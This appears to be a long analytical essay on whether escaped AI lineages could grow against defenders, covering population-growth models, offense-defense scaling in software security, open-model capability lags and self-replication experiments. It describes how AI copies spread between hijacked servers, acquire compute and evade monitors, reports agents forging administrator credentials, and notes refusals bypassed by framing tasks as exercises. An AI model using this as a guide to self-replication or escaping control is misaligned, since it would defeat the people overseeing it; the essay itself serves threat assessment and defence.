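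Agents in very large groups may interfere with each other. Tanaka's group found that agents perform best within a certain range of team sizes and can split into competing camps beyond it, according to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* In a variant of the model that includes this kind of congestion, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. This variant assumes that the congestion is unavoidable. If a lineage could leave surplus units idle or divide them into independent groups, its population would level off rather than decline.

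Better models may gain less from working together. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. A single agent's performance best predicted whether coordination would help or hurt, and above a certain level of performance, extra agents stopped being useful. The last row of the table may therefore exaggerate the better attacker's advantage, since it raises p_ref and leaves β unchanged. If β fell to 0.030, the critical population would be about 1,040 instead of 570. However, an agent that succeeds only 15% of the time is probably still far below the level at which extra agents stop being useful.

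### Losses, scarcity and luck

The model takes μ to be constant, although Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that a larger population might be easier to notice. In their example, with κ at 0.50, each doubling of the population adds about one percentage point to its expected gains per interval. If each doubling also raised losses by 1.1 percentage points, because more units left more traces, the population would never reach a size at which it grew.

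Losses could fall instead. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a model in which monitoring uncovers uncooperative AI behaviour while the uncooperative systems get better at evading detection. In such a contest, μ depends on which side is improving faster, so a defence that contains a lineage one year may not contain it the next.

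Resources may also run short. In the model, a joint success adds units in proportion to the population, which is plausible while a lineage is small compared with the computing power it could take. If each success instead makes room for 200 more units, however many there are already, gains and losses balance at about 390 units, with μ at 0.10 and the other values from the example. Smaller populations grow to that size and larger ones shrink to it, so there is no critical population.

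Average growth can be misleading when a population's growth depends on one joint attempt at a time. With μ at 0.10 and κ at 0.50, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. At the break-even rate, one attempt in five succeeds, but one success and four failures multiply the population by 1.4 × 0.9^4, or about 0.92, so a typical population shrinks. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations become very large. For a typical population to grow, about 24% of attempts must succeed, which would take about 1,900 units instead of 463. But a single success would increase a population of 400 to about 560, past the published threshold of 463. The gap between average and typical growth is smaller if μ and κ are both small.

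Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, shows another way a reassuring test could mislead. Two lineages that would each decline alone can grow exponentially if each helps the other reproduce. Suppose two equally large lineages each shrink by 20% per generation when isolated. If each also helps the other add new copies equal to 30% of its size, both grow by 10% per generation. Crawley and Tanaka allow for different kinds of units but keep the mix fixed as the population changes.

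Switching between controls can cause a similar problem. Cadotte gives an example in which either of two sets of rules would eliminate a population if defenders kept to it, but alternating between them doubles the population every generation. This could happen with two types of copy. Under the first set of rules, each copy of type A leaves two of type B, and type B leaves none. Under the second, each copy of type B leaves two of type A, and type A leaves none. Either set alone eliminates the population within two generations. But if defenders switch sets every generation, starting with the first, a population that starts as type A can always reproduce. Real defences are unlikely to alternate so regularly, but testing each one separately would not reveal the danger.

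The model also holds each unit's capability fixed, but a lineage might learn or build better successors. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes an Anthropic test in which notes passed down from earlier copies raised a small AI model's success rate from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

### No measured rate of hostile growth

Nobody has measured μ, κ or *p* for an AI population spreading against real opposition. EleutherAI says almost all of today's uncooperative AI behaviour is an accidental by-product of AI development, and that uncooperative models cannot yet survive without human help. There is therefore no natural outbreak to estimate these parameters from.

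The nearest figure comes from Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that some models can already replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. They think that an AI able to spread without a data centre might double its numbers within days, and that it would be hard to stop because there would be no central point to shut off. If the number of copies doubled every three days when nobody was removing them, defenders would need to eliminate about 21% of them each day to stop the growth. Whether they could do so depends on how quickly they can find copies in the real world, which the doubling time doesn't measure.

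A wide range of agent numbers remains untested, even in laboratories. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published multi-agent security results stop at 16. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments, measure how their success rate changes, and repeat the measurements for each new generation of models. Such tests would improve estimates of *p* and β more than estimates of μ, because developers choose the defences in a test but do not control those an escaped population would face.

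### Growing without causing a catastrophe

The model does not include harm, so a population can pass the growth threshold without getting closer to the catastrophic threshold. Cadotte likewise treats reproductive success and human interests as separate, so connecting them requires an additional premise about how the population affects people.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point about Anthropic's results. He said that running a small model on cheap devices was not a security crisis, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

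Conversely, a shrinking lineage can be dangerous, because it keeps working until it dies out. A population of 1,000 independently working units that shrinks by 5% per interval, as in the example with *q* at 0.10, does as much work before dying out as 20,000 units would do in one interval. If a catastrophic plan took 15,000 units' worth of work and could be divided among the units, they would finish it after about 28 intervals, with roughly 250 left. If defenders raised μ from 0.10 to 0.15, the total would halve to 10,000 and the plan would fail.

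## Whether better aligned AI becomes better defence

The argument that later escapes matter less assumes that defences improve as aligned AI becomes more capable. This assumption would be wrong if attackers gained more than defenders from the same advance in AI, or if defenders learned how to protect something but never did so. Computer security offers the best evidence on both points, because AI systems now find software flaws much faster than people fix them.

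### How extra effort shifts the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more. They model a conflict as a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. The ratio of investment an attacker needs can change with scale, though earlier scholars often treated it as fixed, so that an attacker might always need three dollars for each dollar the defender spent. For example, a wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, which an invader can go around.

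Their model of hacking starts with *N* undiscovered flaws in the defender's software. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

*S* = *A*(1 − *D*/*N*),

as long as neither side has found all *N*. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 useful ones. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25. At 90 each it is back down to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Equal improvements help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

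Garfinkel and Dafoe were not writing about escaped AI, but the formula shows how the fixed-model claim differs from the newest-model claim. If an old model can find 20 flaws and the defenders go from finding 20 to finding 80, the model's useful flaws fall from 16 to 4. More defence always helps against a fixed model. If the newest model improves in step with the defenders, its useful flaws rise from 16 to 25 as both sides go from 20 to 50, then fall back to 16 as both reach 80. The newest-model claim is therefore false while both sides go from 20 to 50 and true as they go from 50 to 80.

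An average number of flaws also makes the defence look better than it is, because an attacker may need only one. If an attacker knows ten flaws picked at random and defenders have closed half of all flaws, at least one of the ten is almost certain to work. If defenders have closed 90%, the chance is still about 65%. It falls to about 10% only when they have closed 99%, so much of the protection comes from the last few repairs.

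The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest. But programmers constantly write new code, so defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they plausibly would when using similar AI tools.

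A third assumption, that a flaw counts as closed once the defender finds it, matters most in 2026. If defenders repair only a fraction *f* of the flaws they find, the formula becomes *S* = *A*(1 − *fD*/*N*). With equal effort on both sides, the attacker's advantage then peaks when each has found *N*/(2*f*) flaws. If *f* is less than one half, that number is larger than *N*, so neither side can reach it, and better AI keeps helping the attacker until both sides know every flaw in the software.

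### The head start of the leading developers

Defenders would do better than this if they had the best AI before attackers did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why that might often happen. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so training a model to a given level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs have an access effect, since more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, since a given budget buys a better model.

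The largest developers benefit from the performance effect too. They reach a new capability first, and by the time smaller companies and eventually individuals can afford it, the leaders have better models. If the capability is dangerous, the leaders have some time to prepare. A developer whose model is first to find a certain kind of software flaw could use it to repair those flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

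This works only if the head start is longer than the time it takes to build the defence. An escape can remove the head start. Pilz and his co-authors mostly imagine capabilities spreading as training gets cheaper, though they note that a developer can also publish a model's weights or have them stolen. An escape doesn't depend on cheaper training either. If a model escapes on the day its developer finishes training it, nobody has had time to use it for defence, whereas if it escapes four years later, defenders have had four years. The head start is therefore a good reason to believe the fixed-model claim but a weak reason to believe the newest-model claim.

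Pilz and colleagues also discuss tasks where performance reaches a ceiling, so a better model gives its owner little protection. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later advances brought the leaders almost nothing while everyone else caught up. Leaders near a ceiling can still run more or faster copies, but their ability to hold off an attacker then depends mostly on whether the field favours attack or defence.

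Some fields may favour attack so strongly that superior AI isn't enough for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model of protein behaviour might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Biology may also be an exception to the rule that the biggest developers reach new capabilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed roughly a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model from about the same time. A small group could therefore develop a dangerous biological tool before any of the leading companies had prepared for it.

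### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In April 2026 Anthropic put the idea of a defensive head start into practice with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing it to the public, the company gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, under the name Project Glasswing. In June it extended access to roughly 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody builds the defensive AI beforehand.

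Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

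Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. By May 22 the company had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic also explained the low count by noting that many reports were recent and that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it.

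Five months later the number of repairs was still low. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which covers flaws of every severity found by Mythos Preview and its other models. These were the figures on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without that review | 5,087 |
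| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. If *f* in the extended formula were 12%, far below one half, general progress in AI would keep helping attackers. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, since maintainers will eventually repair more of these flaws. But the trend isn't reassuring. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites an earlier count of 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 were patched. Between then and November, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and maintainers patched about 530 more. The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws roughly tripled.

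Independent researchers doubt the figures. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the gap between discoveries and repairs. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 that Anthropic claims. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it isn't disinterested. Both numbers lead to the same conclusion about the pace of repair.

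VulnCheck also questions how useful the discoveries are. Of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes real bugs that nobody intends to fix, and the scanning service leaves such checking to the maintainers. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. Defenders may have repaired the others in time, or most may never have been much use to an attacker. If most were of little use, repairing them raises the catastrophic threshold by less than their number suggests.

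One of VulnCheck's figures may be good news for defenders. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck treats this as a failure because it thinks other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But if independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, their discoveries are correlated, which favours the defence in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. However, some of the duplicates could be Anthropic's own findings recorded twice.

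Repairs go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Mozilla fixed the flaws it found, and customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and proposes repairs, patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says these repairs were faster largely because the companies were fixing their own software and did not have to go through volunteers. So more capable AI improves defence where somebody has the staff and the authority to act on what it finds.

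### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and Anthropic's count doesn't cover installation. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an attempt by Tuskira, a security company, to estimate the delay that remains after a patch is available. Tuskira found that in the first nine weeks of Anthropic's open-source reports, the model produced about 25 verified findings a day, while only about 1.5 a day were repaired. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so they weren't ignoring the reports.

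After a maintainer writes a patch, databases have to list it, security scanners have to update and companies have to check that it doesn't break anything, since a patch can change a program's timing or make it reject data it used to accept. Companies commonly spend two to six weeks on these checks, and longer for regulated equipment or devices with built-in software. The same flaw may also exist in many copies. A flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can affect at least 18 other software packages. Tuskira estimates that the whole delay, from a private report to a working patch inside a company, is three to five months, based on the steps involved rather than measurements of actual repairs.

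Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7 and released a public version of the model with added safeguards, Claude Fable 5, in June. Partners therefore had a head start of about two months, during which the public had no access to a comparable Anthropic model. If Tuskira is right, many companies would still have been waiting at the end of that period for repairs to flaws reported on the first day. The safeguards extended the head start against ordinary misuse, but they would do less against an escaped model, which might be running without the filters its developer places around the public version.

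AI has made it riskier to take months to install a patch. A published patch shows attackers where the old flaw was, and according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team found that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can piece together an attack from public clues even before developers disclose the flaw.

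Unpatched software is not always exposed, however. The flawed code might never run, or another control might block access to it. Tuskira recommends checking for these conditions before treating a flaw as an emergency. Anthropic advises organisations to require a second proof of identity at login and to keep thorough logs, since neither measure depends on a patch arriving in time. The second proof would stop a lineage that guesses a password, even if every program on the network were out of date.

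### AI on both sides at Hugging Face

A direct test of the premise would put AI attackers and AI defenders on the same network, improve both and measure which side gained more. Tests such as ExploitGym measure only how well a model attacks. The July attack on Hugging Face had AI on both sides, but it was not a controlled experiment.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to sort through security alerts, a combination of which revealed an intrusion. Its staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents took hours, instead of the usual days, to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

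The staff had first tried to do this work with leading commercial models. They had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had published, and ran it on its own machines. This also meant that stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face doesn't name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

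Hugging Face published its account on July 16, five days before OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from a model evaluation. At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model it was facing, only that no usage policy was restraining the model. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, and added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

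The case is good evidence that AI can help defenders, including AI less capable than the best available. It is weaker evidence that AI can stop an attack in progress. The agents had already moved through several groups of servers over a weekend, and much of the AI analysis went into working out what they had done. Afterwards Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that part of the delay was in getting people to respond, which a more intelligent detection system would not have fixed by itself.

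Developers can partly solve the problem of refusals by exempting defenders they trust. According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to the company's strongest models, with fewer requests blocked. An exemption is most useful to a defender who obtained it before the attack. It also gives attackers a reason to steal the defender's account, since they would then face fewer restrictions.

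The law can restrict defenders in other ways. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling customers' access, according to the Atlantic Council. Defenders also generally need permission to act on somebody else's computer. If an aligned system finds a lineage's copy on a company's server, it may have to persuade the owner to shut the machine down, or wait for the police to get the authority to act. Copies on servers in ten countries could require ten such procedures. Better AI might prepare the requests faster, but officials and owners would still decide when to grant them.

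### Defences that have to be built

Copying a software patch costs almost nothing, but factories have to make air filters, disease sensors and spare transformers, and people have to install them. An AI system could double the quality of a filter's design without increasing the number of filters installed.

Defences against airborne disease depend heavily on coverage. Buterin estimates that three measures could together cut transmission by a factor of 18: cleaner air by 75%, testing and quarantine by two thirds, and stronger immunity by a third. If each measure reaches only half of the places or people it should, and the gaps fall independently, each cut is halved on average and the combined factor drops to about 2.9. If each patient would infect 18 others without these measures, full coverage reduces that number to one, but half coverage leaves it at about six, and the epidemic still grows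 quickly.

Attackers also need physical equipment. A lineage trying to make a pathogen must find a laboratory, materials and probably human helpers, all of which give defenders a chance to notice. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Davidson similarly argued that a six-month lag among the defenders would matter little, because he expected both an AI takeover and the installation of physical defences to take years. Kokotajlo agreed that defenders would have more leeway if superhuman AI arrived later. He also accepted that a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular plan, such as a biological attack, if it prepared in time.

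But the two sides do not need to build equal amounts. A pathogen copies itself, so a small laboratory could threaten a country, while the defenders would have to equip most of the country's buildings. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later research, but their analysis of missiles shows how more attacks can get through as both sides grow. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor destroys its target 80% of the time, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, or 200 out of a thousand. Scaling up eventually helps the defender of a computer system because the system has a limited number of flaws to fix, but the defender of a ship probably can't launch enough interceptors to block every path.

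Disease lies somewhere between these cases. An epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so defenders can succeed without protecting everybody. But an attacker may be able to design many pathogens, and a vaccine against one may be useless against the next. Filters handle this better because they remove airborne particles of any kind. The premise that better aligned AI becomes better defence is most convincing for software whose owners can repair it themselves, and least convincing for biology, where an attack could succeed long before anyone has installed the equipment that AI helped to design.

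### Hardening targets or hunting attackers

Filters and patches make a target harder to attack, whoever the attacker is. Buterin wants most defensive work to do this. He calls it armouring the sheep, as opposed to hunting down all the wolves. He is responding to discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future technology could let a few people destroy civilisation. Those discussions often conclude that only a single dominant power with surveillance everywhere could keep the world safe. Buterin objects that rival countries would not accept such a power, and that a strong hostile AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

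Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is available, but he doubts that it always is. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour that always works isn't feasible. A world where violent crime was impossible would be better than one with police, but nobody knows how to build it. He would decide case by case.

The population model strengthens Kokotajlo's reply in the case of an escaped lineage. In that model, hardening lowers the success rate *q*, while hunting raises the loss rate μ. If no units were ever lost, hardening could slow or stop the population's growth but could not make it shrink. Some units would fail by accident, however. If accidents remove 1% of units in each interval and κ is 0.50, as before, hardening alone must push the success rate below 0.02 before the population declines. If hunting raises total losses to 10%,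 hardening only needs to push the success rate below the earlier figure of 0.20.

Hardening still has an advantage over hunting because it works against copies that nobody has found. Two copies on a neglected server would escape the hunters for a long time, but they could do little with stolen passwords if every bank and hospital required a second proof of identity. Hardening can keep a surviving lineage below the catastrophic threshold, and hunting can stop it from using the time to grow. The case for hunting is therefore strongest where hardening is slow, as it is against pathogens.

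Buterin's worry about hijacked surveillance also applies here, because a hunting system needs access to many networks and the power to shut machines down if it is to remove units quickly. Agents forged administrator credentials inside OpenAI. A lineage that did the same in a worldwide hunting system would gain a map of the defenders' networks and the power to switch parts of them off. Defenders could limit the damage by splitting the system among countries and companies, each with its own keys, but they would then respond more slowly when copies cross from one network to another.

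## How strong an escaped lineage is at the start

The argument that later escapes matter less also assumes that a lineage starts out weaker than the defending side. It could be weaker because its models are less capable than the best aligned systems, or because it has less computing power, money and freedom to act openly. Nearly every lineage would be short of resources, but whether its models would also be less capable depends on which model escapes.

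An old model would be years behind the frontier. A current open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, would be months behind. An unreleased model might be more capable than anything the public could use against it.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers measure an open model's capability lag by checking how much earlier a closed model, one that its developer keeps on its own servers, reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Comparisons of single models are rough, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6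 is 148 to 159.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat longer lag in hacking. AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best hackers of its time, so its lag on that test was more than seven months.

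AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. But AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows a similar pattern, with open models four months behind on a general index and up to eight months on METR's longer tasks. A lineage would have to carry out long plans, so the longer lags are probably more relevant. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, where it was the best open model in October 2026.

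| Published | What the tests measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, AISI | General ability | about 4 months |
| December 2025, AISI | Long tasks | up to 8 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026, AISI | Hacking, two models | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much for these figures to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another general index, had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60. If progress speeds up, a lineage four months behind will be further behind in ability than it would be today.

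AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would match the recent jump in hacking ability made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open models now show signs of following. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Similar attacks cost about twice as much with Mythos Preview, but the tests differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 is as good.

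How far a lineage lags behind the frontier also depends on its hardware. The leading open models need several expensive chips. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so a lineage confined to such cards could be up to a year behind.

### Why a lineage does not stay frozen at its escape date

If a 2026 model escaped in 2030 and only copied itself, the lineage would still consist of 2026 models, because copies of a weights file are identical. Evolution would not easily change this. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tests models that reproduce with inherited variation. Tiny models can evolve into tools for very narrow jobs, but the only real large language model tested, one of the smallest available, could not pass on its full competence within the computing budget.

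Training a better model from scratch would take a lineage a long time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2.5. A lineage with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their maximum speed, would need between five and six months to do that many. Training xAI's Grok 4 would take it about 40 years, based on a more speculative estimate from Epoch. But the lineage can download Kimi K2.5 in hours, because Moonshot has published it.

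Let *C*₀ be the capability of the escaped model, *F*(*t*) the capability of the frontier at time *t*, and ℓ the lag of open models. A lineage that always runs the better of its original model and the best open one has capability

*C*(*t*) = max[*C*₀, *F*(*t* − ℓ)].

If ℓ is six months, a 2026 model that escapes in 2030 starts four years behind the frontier, but its lineage is only six months behind as soon as it installs the best open model. A frontier model that escapes gains nothing from open models for the first six months. After that, open models overtake it, and the lineage advances as fast as they do.

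The fixed-model claim therefore holds for an old model but may not hold for the lineage it starts. If open models advance faster than defences, the lineage gains on the defences without doing any research. Even if both advance at the same rate, the lineage does not fall further behind.

*Ecology of AI Agents* lists downloading open models onto hijacked computers as one way for a population to add units. Another is stealing the access keys that customers use to run closed models. Stolen keys could reduce the capability lag to zero, but the models would still run on their developer's servers, behind its filters, and the developer could cancel the keys.

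There is some evidence that AI systems can install a model other than their own. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into a server and set up an open model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse. In a minority of successful runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without being told to, instead of copying them from the machine they started on.

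A newly installed model might not cooperate, though. Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused the task in 62% of its runs against the first target. Air and colleagues found its refusals inconsistent and could get around them by presenting the task as an exercise. Further training can also remove them. The lineage also could not be sure that a more capable model would pursue its goals. It could keep the old model in charge and give the new one only narrow jobs, but it would not get the full benefit of the new model.

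### An unreleased model

These lags don't apply to a model that escapes before its developer releases it. The lineage would then start out at least as capable as the best aligned systems. Outside defenders would have to rely on weaker models, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack.

The difference can be large even when the stronger model is already on sale. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model that was about to become open. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, whereas the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best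 models could run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards.

These tests measure how well a model attacks, and a weaker model might still be a good defender. But a company that used Kimi K3 to decide which of its security flaws were dangerous might dismiss some that a stronger model could exploit.

The developer of the escaped model would still have the weights, so in principle its lag would be zero. But it might not dare to use them, since another copy could have the same faults. When OpenAI locked away its research model after the July incident, it also gave up the chance to use it for defence.

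A developer that falls back on its previous model gives the lineage a lead of one generation, which can be large. In Air and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of runs, and its successor, released about three months later, succeeded in 81%. A lineage with such a lead would be weaker than the defenders only in resources, and it would have to use its lead before they used their greater resources against it.

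### Tests of self-replication

A lineage's starting strength also depends on whether it can use a foothold to make more working copies of itself. RepliBench, a set of self-replication tests that AISI researchers published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. In these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families.

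AISI has since tracked 11 of the tasks across many models. According to its trends report, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at the early stages, such as renting a cloud server, but struggled to install copies and keep access to them.

AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time.

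Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could complete a whole sequence: break into a server running a deliberately flawed web application, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. The open models copied themselves, while the closed models copied Qwen3.5-122B because they could not reach their own weights. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused.

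| Model | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33% |

Some of these rates are much lower if refusals count as failures. Qwen3.5-122B falls from 19% to 7%, and GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%.

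Most of the recent progress was in copying. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in every run in which it did not refuse, but rarely got the copied model working. Claude Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, but it was much better at installing a working copy. So on easy targets, the best models had largely overcome the difficulty with installation that AISI saw in 2025. Air and colleagues did not test whether a copy could keep running while somebody tried to remove it.

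Some copies went on to make further copies. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, breaking into each in a different way. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Each target had a different flaw, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to the copies rather than the targets.

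These experiments were much easier than a real escape. Each target had one simple flaw, no firewall and no monitoring. It also held login details that real web applications rarely expose, and had chips powerful enough to run the model. The agents knew its address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

The speed of copying supports their view. One replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. If every copy made another each hour, ten days would allow 240 doublings, and the lineage would run out of suitable machines within two days. Its size would then depend on how many suitable machines it could find and hold.

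The researchers told the agents to replicate. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to do so without being told to. Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety frameworks. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a category that does not delay releases.

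### How much computing power a lineage could get

A lineage could try to run models on hijacked computers, much as criminals already use them to mine cryptocurrency. Renting computers might work better, because few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips, and the owner of expensive chips would probably notice if they were suddenly busy.

Rental prices give a rough idea of how many chips a lineage could afford without a legitimate business. According to Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A lineage that stole $1 million a year could therefore rent roughly 60 to 110 of them, and one that stole $100 million a year could rent about 6,000 to 11,000. $100 million is a tiny fraction of Sourbut's figure for the yearly damage from cybercrime, though criminals earn much less than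 the damage they cause.

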